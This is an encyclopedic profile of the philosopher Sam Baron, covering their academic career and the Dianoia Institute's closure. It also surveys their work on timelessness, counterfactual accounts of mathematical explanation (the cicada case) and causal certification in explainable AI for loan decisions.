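# Sam Baron: from metaphysics and explanation to the philosophy of AI

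## Training, academic posts, funding and collaborators

Sam Baron is an Australian philosopher and a professor at the University of Melbourne. They work mainly in metaphysics, the study of what reality is like at its most basic level, and in the philosophy of science and mathematics. They became known for work on whether time exists and on how mathematical facts can help explain physical ones. Since 2023 they have also published on artificial intelligence, mostly on what it takes to explain an AI system's decisions.

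These subjects are connected by explanation, and in particular by the use of counterfactuals to explain things. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different, such as "had her income been higher, the bank would have approved the loan". AI researchers took an interest in counterfactuals because many machine learning models are opaque "black boxes", meaning that nobody can explain their outputs from their inner workings. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to let people understand why an AI system gave the output it did. One popular method is to tell the loan applicant which different inputs would have led to a different answer, without describing the model's inner workings. Some philosophers object that this gives no causal understanding. Baron now leads a University of Melbourne project that starts from this objection, *An Interventionist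 Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. By 2020, Baron had already published papers on how counterfactuals explain, though those papers were about mathematics.

AI is still a small part of Baron's output. Baron lists 81 journal articles, published or then forthcoming, in a *Curriculum Vitae* with entries up to 2024, and three of them concern AI. In an earlier *Curriculum Vitae*, from around 2019, Baron gave their specialisations as metaphysics, the philosophy of mathematics and metaphilosophy (the study of philosophy's own methods), but not AI. Baron's interest in AI predates their first paper on it, since they co-supervised Anna Sawyer's doctorate on the ethics of AI between 2018 and 2020. Baron and Sawyer have since written a handbook chapter on disagreement and AI.

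### Education and early posts

Baron studied philosophy at the University of Western Australia in Perth from 2003 to 2007, finishing with honours and a prize for the honours year. Baron then did a doctorate at the University of Sydney from 2008 to 2012, writing the thesis in the Centre for Time, according to a biography from the University of Western Australia (2017). The centre dates from 2002 and brings philosophers together with physicists and psychologists, according to the University of Sydney's *Centre for Time* page. Baron is still a member.

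Baron's first publication, written with Peter Evans and Kristie Miller, came out in 2010, while Baron was a doctoral student. It is about whether we can conclude that there is no time from physical theories that leave time out. Baron published a book on the same theme in 2022.

After the doctorate Baron stayed in Sydney, first as a research associate and then on a postdoctoral fellowship that started in 2013. Baron's CV has the fellowship running to 2015, but a speaker's biography for a 2025 University of Sydney talk, *Trust, Explainability and AI*, has the Sydney years ending in 2014. By then the University of Western Australia had hired Baron as a lecturer. They became a senior lecturer there in 2017 and moved to a research fellowship in 2018. Before that fellowship Baron had a substantial teaching load, including Formal Logic, which had 676 students in 2017, and a metaphysics course called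 "A User's Guide to Time Travel".

### The Dianoia Institute

In January 2020 Baron moved to Melbourne to join the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, a research centre that Australian Catholic University (ACU) had set up the year before. The institute is named after Plato's word for the reasoning that takes a person from opinion to knowledge. Its declared aim was to become a world leader in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, which puts most weight on explicit argument and logical precision. In the university's announcement (ACU, 2019), vice-chancellor Greg Craven spoke of a commitment to "make philosophy one of the strongest areas of research in the University". The founding director was Stephen Finlay, who came from the University of Southern California and works on the meaning of moral language. He wanted 25 to 30 researchers within a few years.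 By August 2019 the philosophy news site Daily Nous had listed nine appointments for that year, including Baron's, in addition to six existing staff (*Australia’s New Institute of Philosophy Makes Several Hires*, 2019).

Baron rose quickly there. Daily Nous described the post as a senior research fellowship, but Baron's own record lists them as an associate professor from 2020. They became deputy director in 2021 and full professor in 2022.

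In September 2023, ACU published a draft plan to close the institute. The staff protested in *Statement by Dianoia Institute of Philosophy on Proposed ACU Change Plan* (2023), published on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. By their count, the plan would cut the jobs of 13 philosophers and 35 academic posts in history, political science, theology and religious studies. Many of the philosophers had left permanent jobs elsewhere and moved their families to join the institute. The staff also disputed the financial case for the plan, arguing that spending on academics had been flat since 2017 and that the deficits began only in 2022, after a change of administration.

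ACU (2023) replied that it was not giving up philosophy, only proposing to merge it into the Institute for Religion and Critical Inquiry and the wider faculty. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Abid Khan, told Times Higher Education (*Catholic university cuts ‘ability to engage with own heritage’*, 2023) that bringing research and teaching closer together would benefit both staff and students.

The final version, ACU's *Academic Final Change Management Plan* (2023), came out on 12 October and kept the plan to close the institute. ACU acknowledged that the institute held "a world-class collection of researchers", but objected that its research did not inform what the School of Philosophy taught and that it had the equivalent of 14 full-time continuing academics against the school's 6.4. Philosophy had a student load equivalent to 425 full-time students, mostly in core curriculum courses. Student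 income paid for most of the work in ACU's research institutes, and student demand had not fully recovered from the pandemic.

ACU therefore abolished every academic post in the institute except the director's, which it put under review. It created five new posts that combined teaching with research and invited the displaced staff to apply for them. Daily Nous reported in *ACU Finalizes Plan to Close Dianoia Institute of Philosophy* (2023) that ACU dismissed nine philosophers as a result.

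If spending on academics really was flat, the philosophers did not cause the deficit, but that does not answer ACU's point about the balance between research and teaching. ACU had, however, deliberately created that imbalance only four years earlier. It assured the director, Stephen Finlay, in 2023 that his job was safe, then let him go too in 2024, according to Daily Nous's *Finlay to Illinois at Urbana-Champaign* (2025). ACU's own notice, *Professor Stephen Finlay*, said he was leaving "to pursue alternative opportunities".

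Baron's posts at ACU ended in 2023. On 9 January 2024, PhilJobs' *Appointments in Philosophy* announced Baron's appointment as associate professor at the University of Melbourne, starting that year.

On paper, the Melbourne post was a step down from full professor. The university's staff page, *Prof Samuel Baron*, now lists Baron as professor again. The biography for the Sydney talk in August 2025 still had them as associate professor, but the Australian Research Council called them "Prof" when it announced a fellowship that began in March 2026. The promotion therefore probably came in late 2025 or very early in 2026, though the biography may have been out of date and the council's database could have carried the title over from ACU.

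### Grants

Most of Baron's research funding has come from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds most Australian research outside medicine. Two ARC grants began in 2018. The larger was a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, a fellowship that pays for a junior academic's research time. It was worth A$336,905 and was titled "Timelessness in Physics and Philosophy". Baron planned to hold it at the University of Western Australia until 2021 but left after two years. The award seems to have moved with them, because the author note on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Out of Time*, Baron's 2022 book on timelessness, lists them as being at ACU and still holding an ARC fellowship on the subject.

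The second 2018 grant, A$200,232, funded a joint project on scientific, philosophical and everyday views of time. Baron shared it with Kristie Miller and David Braddon-Mitchell, both at Sydney, and Alastair Wilson was a partner investigator. It ran from June 2018 to April 2024, according to Research Data Australia's *Discovery Projects*. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both very successful theories, but they conflict with each other, and physicists have several rival proposals for reconciling them. According to the summary in Research Link Australia's *Discovery Projects*, the team planned to examine how three of these proposals fit with the way people see the world and experience themselves in it.

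In 2022 the Icelandic Research Fund awarded Baron, Finnur Dellsén, Insa Lawler, James Norton and Daniel Stoljar about 63.7 million krónur, roughly A$720,000, to study whether philosophy makes progress and what that progress would consist of. Metaphilosophy was already among Baron's specialisations in 2019, although the project seems unlike the grants for research on time.

The largest award to Baron alone, by far, is an Australian Research Council (ARC) Future Fellowship, a four-year scheme for mid-career researchers, which runs from March 2026 to February 2030. The ARC's record, *New Causal Foundations for Space and Time*, lists the award as A$1,238,320 when announced and A$1,265,828 now, about as much as the three earlier grants combined.

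It addresses a problem about experiments, which happen at a particular place and time. Recent physics suggests that space and time do not exist at certain scales, and physicists need new data from them to understand gravity. If so, it is unclear what it would mean to do an experiment at those scales. Baron proposes to give causation the role that space and time normally play in the framework of science, and to produce what the summary calls a "seed-bank of models" for philosophers and physicists to use. The collaborators are in England, India, Switzerland and the United States.

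The application's national interest statement also cites quantum technologies that might add A$6.1 billion to Australia's economy by 2045. Progress on quantum gravity might conceivably contribute to those technologies, but a theory of causation is several steps removed from them. The clearer benefit is conceptual, since physicists would have some account of what an experiment is when they can't take space and time for granted.

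The ARC is also funding the project on explainable AI, starting in 2026. This is the first of Baron's large grants to deal with AI. An early sign of the interest in explanation behind the project is a much smaller grant of A$20,000 from Western Australia in 2014, for a workshop on what metaphysical and scientific explanation have in common.

### Collaborators

Baron often co-writes, mostly with different people on different subjects. The longest partnership is with Kristie Miller, a professor at Sydney and joint director of the Centre for Time, who co-wrote 19 of the 81 articles, a 2018 textbook on the philosophy of time and the 2022 book. They write mainly about what would be left of causation, and of ordinary thought about time, if there were no time. Well outside metaphysics, they published three papers with Tom Dougherty in 2015 on why women are under-represented among philosophy students,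 one of which drew on evidence from Sydney. In 2025, Baron, Miller and three others published a paper on how much each of them causally contributed to writing it.

Jonathan Tallant, of the University of Nottingham, is the third author of the 2022 book. *Temporal fictionalism for a timeless world* (Baron, Miller and Tallant 2021) defends the view that if physics turns out to be timeless, people should treat their thinking about time as a kind of fiction. The three also write about grounding, the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other. Baron and Tallant have written, without Miller, on Ockham's razor, the principle that a theory should not posit more than it needs.

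Mark Colyvan, also at Sydney, is Baron's main collaborator on mathematics. They have written six articles together, most of them on explanation, including two with Ellie Ripley. This is the collaboration that matters most for Baron's later work on AI, because it includes the attempt to explain mathematical facts using counterfactuals.

Baron's work with Baptiste Le Bihan is about spacetime in quantum gravity, the unfinished theory that would cover both gravity and quantum mechanics. In *Causal Theories of Spacetime*, Baron and Le Bihan (2023) argue that causal relations are more basic than relations in space and time and give rise to them. Older causal theories had treated the two kinds of relation as the same. The Future Fellowship seems to continue this work, since it also treats causation as more basic.

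James Norton began as a student of Miller and Baron, who were the main and associate supervisors of Norton's doctorate on grounding. Norton now has a permanent post at the University of Tasmania. Norton and Baron write about explanation in metaphysics and about how philosophers should do their work, and the Icelandic project is in the same area.

Andrew Latham and Baron have written papers on whether the ordinary view of how objects last through time matches a particular philosophical theory, and on why people would rather have a pain in the past than in the future. They have also run a user study of explainable AI in medicine with Somogy Varga, so they have extended their practice of checking philosophical claims against what people think from time to AI.

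### AI convenor and broadcaster

Since 2024 Baron has been AI Convenor (Research) for the whole University of Melbourne, a service role they hold alongside their philosophy post. They have also chaired the media committee of the Australasian Association of Philosophy since 2022.

Baron wrote and presented a three-part series on death in 2016 and a four-part series on time in 2021 for *The Philosopher's Zone*, a programme on Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. In 2021 they also produced six interviews with other philosophers for the programme. Between 2020 and 2024 they wrote 22 popular articles, nearly all for *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public, and they put the total readership at 2.8 million. Most of the articles are about physics, including warp drives, wormholes and black holes. One from 2021 is about armed robot dogs, and by 2023 Baron was writing about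 the emotional outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and about whether counterfactuals could help to make sense of AI. Interviewers in 2021 and 2022 mostly asked Baron about time, physics and mathematics, but both of the radio interviews listed for 2024 were about AI.

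## Early work on time and mathematical explanation

### Presentism and timelessness

In the early 2010s Baron often wrote about presentism, the view that only the present exists. The main rival view, eternalism, is that past and future things exist too. A familiar objection to presentism is that presentists struggle to explain what makes claims about the past true. For example, it is true that there were dinosaurs, and something about the world ought to make it true. Presentists can't appeal to the dinosaurs themselves, because they deny that dinosaurs exist. They can't appeal to fossils either, because there would still have been dinosaurs if every fossil had crumbled away.

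One reply is that truths about the past depend on how things were, not on how things are. Baron rejected this in *Tensed Supervenience: A No-Go for Presentism* (2013). The bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Sam Baron* page lists it among six papers on presentism from 2012 to 2015. In *The Priority of the Now* (2015), Baron tried a compromise in which past things exist but depend on the present, which is more basic. Truths about the past then have something to make them true, but only because the compromise gives up presentism's defining claim that only present things exist.

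Presentists and eternalists both assume that time exists. *What is temporal error theory?* (Baron and Miller 2015) laid the groundwork for denying this. Timelessness is the hypothesis that reality contains no time at its most basic level, and the reason to take it seriously comes from physics. Quantum mechanics describes how a system changes as a clock outside the system runs. General relativity has no such clock, because time is part of spacetime, which bends in response to matter. A theory of quantum gravity has to reconcile the two. Baron explained in ACU's *The real possibility that time does not exist* that one way to do this is to rebuild the mathematics without a quantity for time. Carlo Rovelli, who advocates an approach called loop quantum gravity, thinks that time is only a product of human perception. Other physicists dismiss this, and Baron grants that building a theory without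 time is "murky and complicated".

In *Out of Time* (2022), Baron, Miller and Tallant consider what it would mean for human life if time did not exist. In a passage reproduced in Secular Frontier's *(Part 4) The Cosmological Argument; or, Blogging Through "Out of Time"* (2022), they report that people who hear about certain discoveries will judge that time does not exist. They take this as a first sign that agency could exist without time. They mainly argue that physics could eliminate time but keep causation, and that causation is enough for people to act. People would still bring things about and could still use evidence to decide what to do.

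The obvious objection is that causation needs time, since causes come before their effects. Baron told ACU that this is among the most robust assumptions of the past 2,000 years of metaphysics, but that they had never seen a compelling argument for it. They suggested that causation may be more basic than time. That shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't explain how anyone could deliberate without a before and an after. Baron's reassurance that past actions would still influence present ones relies on the notions of past and present, which are themselves in doubt. The fictionalism about time that Baron and colleagues defended in 2021 may help, since it would let people keep thinking in terms of before and after without taking those thoughts to be literally true.

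In *Our Concept of Time*, Baron and Miller argue that time is whatever plays the "time role". If so, a theory with no quantity for time could still contain time, provided that something else in it played that role. Baron was still working on this in 2026, when *What Is Time?* came out in the journal Noûs. In *What Could Prototime Be?*, published the same year, Baron and Eskens considered a proposal to interpret quantum mechanics in terms of "prototime" and concluded that prototime is simply time.

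### The time traveller who cannot succeed

Baron and Colyvan's *Time enough for explanation* (2016) brings together Baron's two early subjects. Suppose a time traveller goes back to kill their grandfather before he has had any children. They can't succeed, because then they would never have been born and couldn't have made the trip. Each attempt may fail for an ordinary reason, such as a jammed gun or a slip on the stairs. But logic, rather than any list of such mishaps, explains why the traveller is bound to fail, because success would involve a contradiction.

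Baron and Colyvan argue that mathematics can explain physical facts in the same way. Neither kind of explanation works by giving a cause. In *Explanation Impossible* (2021), they call any explanation of this kind, in which something doesn't happen because it can't, an "explanation by impossibility". If the comparison holds, mathematical explanation is one of several kinds that don't give causes, rather than a strange exception to the rule that explanations do.

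### The cicadas

The standard example comes from Alan Baker's *Are There Genuine Mathematical Explanations of Physical Phenomena?* (2005). Some North American cicadas spend 13 years underground as larvae and others 17. They then emerge in a swarm for about two weeks, breed and die. The question is why the underground periods last 13 and 17 years rather than 12 or 14.

Suppose the cicadas once had predators that also appeared in cycles, of between two and nine years, and that ecological conditions kept the cicadas' cycle between 12 and 18 years. Cicadas do best if they rarely emerge in the same year as a predator. If both start together, a 12-year cicada meets a four-year predator every time it emerges. A 14-year cicada meets it every 28 years, and a 13-year cicada only every 52. The gap between meetings is the lowest common multiple of the two cycles, and it is as long as it can be when the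 two numbers are coprime, meaning they share no factor except 1. Of the numbers from 12 to 18, only 13 and 17 are coprime with everything from two to nine, because only they are prime. Natural selection should therefore favour 13-year and 17-year cycles.

Natural selection and predators explain part of this, but a fact about prime numbers seems to explain part of it too. Baker was interested in this partly because it bears on whether numbers exist. Platonists believe that numbers exist as abstract objects outside space and time, and if science can't explain the insects without numbers, that is some reason to agree. Sceptics reply that numbers only represent lengths of time, as a map represents a coastline, and don't explain anything themselves.

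### Had 13 not been prime

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, assume that the primeness of 13 really does help explain why some cicadas have 13-year life cycles, and try to say how. They start from a common idea about causes. Suzy's throw explains the broken bottle because the bottle would not have broken if she had not thrown the rock. To judge a counterfactual like this, one keeps some facts fixed, changes the fact in question, and follows the change through everything else. They apply the same steps to "had 13 not been prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles". This is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "had" clause could not have been true.

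They give 13 two extra factors, 2 and 6. This conflicts with the fact that 2 × 6 is 12, so they keep less of arithmetic fixed. Their method is to change 13, check for a contradiction, drop whatever causes it, and repeat only until no contradictions remain, so as to keep as much of arithmetic as possible. The result is a substitute for multiplication that gives the usual answer everywhere except that 2 and 6 make 13 instead of 12. They call this a "surgical strike" on 13.

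Baron and colleagues must then show how the change would affect the cicadas. They hold fixed the laws of nature and the shared structure that lets numbers represent years. If 13 now has the factors 2 and 6, then a stretch of 13 years must divide into two-year or six-year stretches. A cicada with a 13-year life cycle would then meet predators with two-year and six-year cycles more often, so 13 years would no longer be a good length and the cicadas would not have evolved it.

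Only the match between numbers and cicada life cycles stays fixed. Numbers also represent the strength of gravity, and if every such match stayed fixed, a change in arithmetic might change the inverse square law. Galaxies might then never form, in which case there would be no cicadas.

The procedure also has to give the right answer when a change should make no difference. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse for the cicadas, and they would still have a 13-year cycle. Nothing would change if 13 had the factors 19 and 23 either, because ecological conditions rule out predators with cycles that long.

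The authors also draw the explanation as a diagram of linked statements, using a method that researchers normally apply to causes. The last statement is that the cicadas will evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years. Removing the two-year predator from the diagram makes it false, and so does changing the fact that 13 and 17 are coprime with 2 and 3. The method treats statements about insects and statements about numbers in the same way.

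The substitute for multiplication conflicts with the rest of arithmetic: six twos make 13, but five twos still make ten, and ten and two still make 12. The authors reply that one need only remove the contradictions that matter to the question. People who imagine Suzy not throwing the rock don't work out what her arm was doing beforehand. But there is some consistent story about her arm, even if nobody tells it, whereas there is no complete and consistent story in which 13 is not prime and everything else about ordinary arithmetic stays the same.

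*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* contains the related criticism that the change alters the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. The 2017 paper has a partial answer. If 17 were not prime, it would still come between 16 and 18 and still be the number of the Star in a tarot pack. Failing that, we can stipulate that the supposition is about 17, as we do when we imagine that a prime minister had lost an election. This is convincing if a number can lose some of its mathematical properties and remain the same number, but many philosophers would deny that it can.

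### Are all counterpossibles true?

A more general objection comes from the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible situations most like the actual one in which its first half holds. The first half of a counterpossible holds in no possible situation, so every counterpossible is trivially true. Because 13 is prime in every possible situation, "Had 13 not been prime, the cicadas would still have had 13-year life cycles" is true, and so is the claim that they would not have had them. If the theory is right, counterpossibles can't show that the cicadas' life cycles depend on 13 being prime.

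Baron and colleagues concede that the standard theory won't work for these counterfactuals. They refer readers to alternatives, several of which add impossible situations to the possible ones, but don't choose between them. They also assume that the explanatory counterfactuals are true, and work out what one would have to keep fixed to get that result. They don't justify keeping those things fixed, but "pass the buck" to whoever wants to defend a counterfactual theory of explanation. Their procedure separates the cicada counterfactuals that seem right from those that seem wrong, but they designed it to do so.

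They do have a good reply to the view that people can't reason about impossible things at all. In 2017 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was true. Mathematicians could still consider what would follow if it were true or if it were false, although one of those suppositions had to be impossible. It would be strange if half of that reasoning had been empty. This is a reason to look for a better theory of counterpossibles, though it doesn't provide one.

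Three years later, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) extended the approach to pure mathematics in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, which considers how one mathematical fact can explain another. They offer a basic counterfactual theory and work through two test cases, the second using counterpossibles. Working in pure mathematics removes one contested step, matching numbers with insects. But the truths involved are all necessary, which makes the standard theory's conclusion even harder to avoid.

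### Trains, gears and flagpoles

Even if some counterpossibles are true in an interesting way, not all of those are explanatory. Suppose a train leaves at 2 p.m. for a station 10 kilometres away, travels at 10 kilometres an hour and arrives at 3 p.m. If 10 divided by 10 had not been 1, the train would not have arrived at 3. This looks as true as the claim about cicadas, but we only use the arithmetic to keep track of speed and distance. Baron had used the train example in an earlier paper, and argued in *Counterfactual Scheming* (2020) that the counterfactual approach, as it stood, could not distinguish explanatory uses of mathematics from other uses.

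Baron's remedy is to add unification, the idea that an explanation is good when it covers many different phenomena. Povich sets out the resulting conditions in *A Scheme Foiled*. A counterpossible explains something only if it fits a general pattern with blanks to fill in. Every way of filling in the blanks must give a truth, and at least two must involve different laws of nature. The cicada case passes this test because the same pattern covers a hypothetical engine, which is governed by mechanics rather than evolution. The company that makes the engine wants it to last as long as possible, and its small gears have two to nine teeth while its large gears have 12 to 18. Large gears with 13 or 17 teeth cause the least wear, for the same reason that the cicadas' cycles work.

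The train example also passes this part of the test. It shares a pattern with the case of a driver who buys fuel at a fixed price per litre, where a similar division gives the amount in the tank. Baron therefore adds another condition. A pattern does not count if a purely physical pattern covers the same results and the mathematical change works only by altering the physical feature in that pattern. The train and the fuel pump both involve a rate, in kilometres per hour or dollars per litre, and one could change the rate without changing arithmetic. Baron thinks no physical change of this kind would cover both the cicadas and the gears.

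Povich thinks there is one, namely a change in how often the cycles coincide. On this view, if the lowest achievable frequency had been different, the cicadas would not have had their 13- or 17-year cycles, and the gears would have been different too. If so, Baron's own leading example fails the test. But Povich's counterfactual isn't obviously true, because it depends on how the frequency comes to be different. Adding an 11-year predator, for example, would change the lowest frequency, but 13 and 17 would still be the best cycles.

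Povich's flagpole example is harder to answer. A flagpole 12.59 feet tall casts a 15-foot shadow when the sun is at 40 degrees, because the tangent of 40 degrees is 12.59 divided by 15. Philosophers agree that the explanation is physical: light travels in straight lines and the pole blocks it. Yet the calculation fits a pattern that also covers a triangular canvas in a painter's studio, where different laws apply, so Baron's theory seems to count the explanation as mathematical. With a small change, the theory would even imply that the shadow explains the height of the pole. Dropping the condition about physical patterns would answer Povich's first objection, about the cicadas, but it would also remove the best hope of excluding the flagpole.

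Povich's other complaint is that the theory leaves out necessity. No one, however skilled, can untie a trefoil knot, a closed loop that crosses itself three times, because it cannot be turned into a plain loop without cutting. Fitting this fact into a general pattern does not explain why success is impossible. The need for unification is also disputed, and Knowles notes that Baron does little to justify it in his 2020 paper.

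### The Pythagorean proposal

Baron soon came to share some of these doubts. In *Mathematical Explanation: A Pythagorean Proposal* (2021), they list both of their counterfactual accounts among the views with controversial commitments. Both accounts need counterpossibles that are not trivially true, and probably a logic that tolerates contradictions. Platonists face a further problem, since something must connect the abstract number 13 to the insects if one is to depend on the other.

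Baron proposes that physical things themselves have some mathematical properties. He calls this view "Partial Pythagoreanism", after the ancient idea that the universe consists of mathematics. When a graph accurately represents a set of bridges, for example, the bridges and the graph have the same structure. On this view, an explanation is mathematical when a property that a system has in every state requires or rules out a mathematical property of one particular state.

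The Prussian city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Such a walk is impossible if more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Baron distinguishes the question of why each walker failed from the question of why nobody could succeed. A walker's route answers only the first, and the second would have an answer even if nobody had ever tried. Nobody could succeed because the arrangement of the bridges rules out the kind of path they needed. This explanation directly addresses necessity, which Povich found missing from the earlier theory.

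The cicada case is harder to explain, because it makes no sense to multiply one length of time by another, so a stretch of years can't literally be prime. Baron defines a similar property using only addition. A stretch of 13 years has this property because the only way to make it up from shorter, equal stretches of whole years is to add one year 13 times. A stretch of 12 years lacks it, because six two-year stretches also add up to 12. Baron then shows that a cycle needs this property to be the best defence against predators. Between 12 and 18 years, only 13 and 17 have it. The structure of time rules out the alternatives, and there is no need to imagine that 13 isn't prime. Baron doubts that time exists at the most basic level of reality, so it is a little odd to rely so heavily on its structure here, but years might still exist at the level of insects.

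The train example is no longer a problem, because the geometry of space and time allows the train to arrive at 3 p.m. or at another time, and only physical facts about its speed and direction determine when it does. Baron admits that they can't rule out a case in which two mathematical properties conflict but the mathematics explains nothing, though they expect that there isn't one.

The proposal is meant for platonists. Someone who doesn't believe in abstract objects might say that the bridges stand in certain relations to each other, and that these relations prevent the walk. Baron replies that this doesn't explain why those relations prevent it. They argue that the explanation is a general fact about every structure of that kind, and that a structure many different things can share is itself abstract. An opponent could accept the general fact and still deny that it requires an extra object,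 so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already believe in numbers.

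## From counterfactuals to causal explanations of AI decisions

### Popular articles and a first paper

While co-supervising Sawyer's doctorate, Baron was still publishing almost entirely on metaphysics and mathematics. Baron's own first article on AI, *Gun-toting robo-dogs look like a dystopian nightmare* (Baron, 2021), was for the general public and appeared in The Conversation. Baron was responding to the news that the American company Ghost Robotics had mounted a sniper rifle on a dog-shaped robot. A remote operator controls the robot, as with most drones, but Baron argued that it horrifies people because they imagine it choosing its targets, as a dog would. Baron opposes autonomous weapons, mainly because they let people feel detached from killing done in their name. If armies will have such weapons anyway, Baron would like them to look like pets, since owners feel responsible for what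 their pets do. A weapon that looks like a family pet might equally make people more comfortable with using it.

Baron submitted their first paper on AI to the journal *Minds and Machines* on 25 October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was published the following June. In January 2023 they introduced its subject to a wider audience in *Philosophers have studied counterfactuals for decades*, an article in The Conversation. Baron wrote that much of philosophy's work on explanation, including some of their own, deals with counterfactuals and might improve explainable AI. To show the harm that unexplained decisions can do, they used Robodebt, an Australian government scheme whose algorithm wrongly put social security recipients into debt. That algorithm was fairly simple, and the mistake came to light once someone explained it in full, but it might not be possible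 to explain a machine learning model that way.

Two later popular articles are about minds. *We want and we fear emotions in our robots*, published in The Conversation in 2023, discussed the sadness and malice that users had reported in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Baron suggested that people want machines to have emotions because emotions make behaviour easier to predict, but also fear it because it would be hard to justify using a being with emotions as a mere tool. Most of the article's evidence comes from films and television, so it bears on how people feel about AI more than on whether Bing felt anything. In *Can AI read our minds?*, Baron and Judge (2024) doubted that brain implants and AI decoders can really read minds. Mind reading would require an exact match between each mental state and a brain state, whereas an implant that moves a cursor can work with a rough correlation. Baron's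 article on counterfactuals had raised a similar worry about XAI, that a correlation between a model's inputs and outputs may not explain its decision.

### The closest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions by stating how a model's inputs would have to change for its output to change. They wanted these counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

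In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) imagines a loan applicant, Sara, who is single and lives in the suburb of Fitzroy. She has an income of 60k, savings of 20k and debts of 200k. The bank's model rejects her application. It would have approved her with 4k more in either income or savings, so the bank tells her that her income and savings were too low.

Many other changes might also have got Sara the loan, and the method needs a way to choose among them. Wachter and colleagues choose the change that is closest to the actual inputs, and measure distance like this:

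d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is an altered version, and k runs over the inputs. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which measures how much that input typically varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes inputs with very different scales comparable. Suppose the deviation is 20,000 for income, 10,000 for savings and 50,000 for debt. Raising Sara's income by 4,000 then counts as a distance of 0.2, raising her savings by 4,000 counts as 0.4, and clearing her debts counts as 4.

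An algorithm then searches for the altered data that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model's output for the altered data is f(x′), and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is zero when these match, and a large λ heavily penalizes any other output. The second term keeps the change small. This method finds only one closest change, which for Sara would be the extra income. Other versions return several, which gives the applicant some choice.

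### What counts as a cause

A 2022 review by Chou and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether this method tells people what caused a decision. Baron set out to settle the question. A counterfactual can be true without identifying a cause. For example, a diamond would not be hard if its molecules were not in a tight lattice, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. Similarly, in an example from Baron's earlier work, if 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself, but numbers can't cause anything.

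Baron identifies causes using interventionism, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed. In Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while all the other variables stay fixed at some value. An intervention sets X directly without changing the other variables. Baron fixes those variables at their actual values. To find out whether Sara's income was a cause of the decision, one would change the income on her form, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. If any other income changes the decision, income was a cause. The new income need not be realistic or close to her real one.

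The test is about the model, and it doesn't establish whether people with higher incomes are in fact more likely to repay their loans.

Baron focuses on causes because, they argue, nobody understands why something happened without a true belief about what caused it. An explanation can feel satisfying and still leave a person with false beliefs. If all understanding of why something happened requires a true belief about its cause, that fits badly with Baron's earlier view that some explanations, including mathematical ones, succeed without giving a cause. But Baron's case for XAI depends only on the narrower claim that someone who wants to know why a bank refused them must know which inputs made the difference.

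### Basic and complete certification

Baron distinguishes two guarantees that a method of explanation might offer. Basic causal certification guarantees that the information the method gives people is always causal. Complete causal certification guarantees that the method also leaves out no cause.

The standard counterfactual method passes the basic test because each counterfactual explanation describes a change that flips the decision while the rest of the form stays the same. If only one input changes, that input meets Woodward's definition of a cause. If several change together, such as income and marital status, Baron treats them as a single variable that meets the definition, and each input is then "part of a cause". He needs these groups because flipping a decision can take changes to 20 or more inputs at once.

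This is a much more favourable view than Baron gave in The Conversation, where they called the counterfactual approach "inadequate" and wrote that the bank could only say that Sara's income and credit score were correlated. The paper is more convincing because the bank does more than observe that richer applicants do better. It runs an experiment by changing one number on Sara's form and watching the result.

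The method fails the complete test, because it looks only for the closest changes. As an illustration, suppose the model approves a loan if income plus savings reach 84k, or if debt is zero. Sara's income and savings come to 80k. With the deviations assumed above, the results are:

| Change to Sara's form | Decision | Distance | Among the closest changes? | A cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 60k to 64k | Approve | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
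| Savings from 20k to 24k | Approve | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Debt from 200k to zero | Approve | 4 | No | Yes |
| Any other suburb | Refuse | – | No | No |

Debt is a cause of the refusal, but Sara never hears about it. That may not matter much to her, since she is unlikely to find 200k. An omission like this matters more to Baron's second applicant, Alex, who suspects that the bank turned him down because of his race. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that puts every change of race further away than any change of income, savings or debt. Race would then never appear among the closest changes, however much it affected the decision. Even an honest bank might leave out race when it is a cause, because some versions of the method only suggest changes that people can make, and nobody can change their race.

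### Two lists

Baron's remedy is to give each applicant two lists. The first contains every cause of the decision, found by applying Woodward's definition to each input and each group of inputs, and ends with a guarantee that there are no others. Applicants can use it to understand and contest the decision. The second contains counterfactual explanations chosen for their practical use. Under the illustrative rule, Sara's first list would include income, savings and debt, and her second would contain advice to earn or save another 4k.

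One list can't easily do both jobs, because a cause may be something the applicant can't change. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, reached a similar conclusion using a different definition of causation, under which knowing the actual causes of an output doesn't tell people how to get a different one. Baron doesn't require the second list to contain the closest changes, since psychologists have found that people often prefer typical cases to minimal ones. A bank or regulator could also use the test for causes before the model goes into service, to check whether race is ever a cause of a decision.

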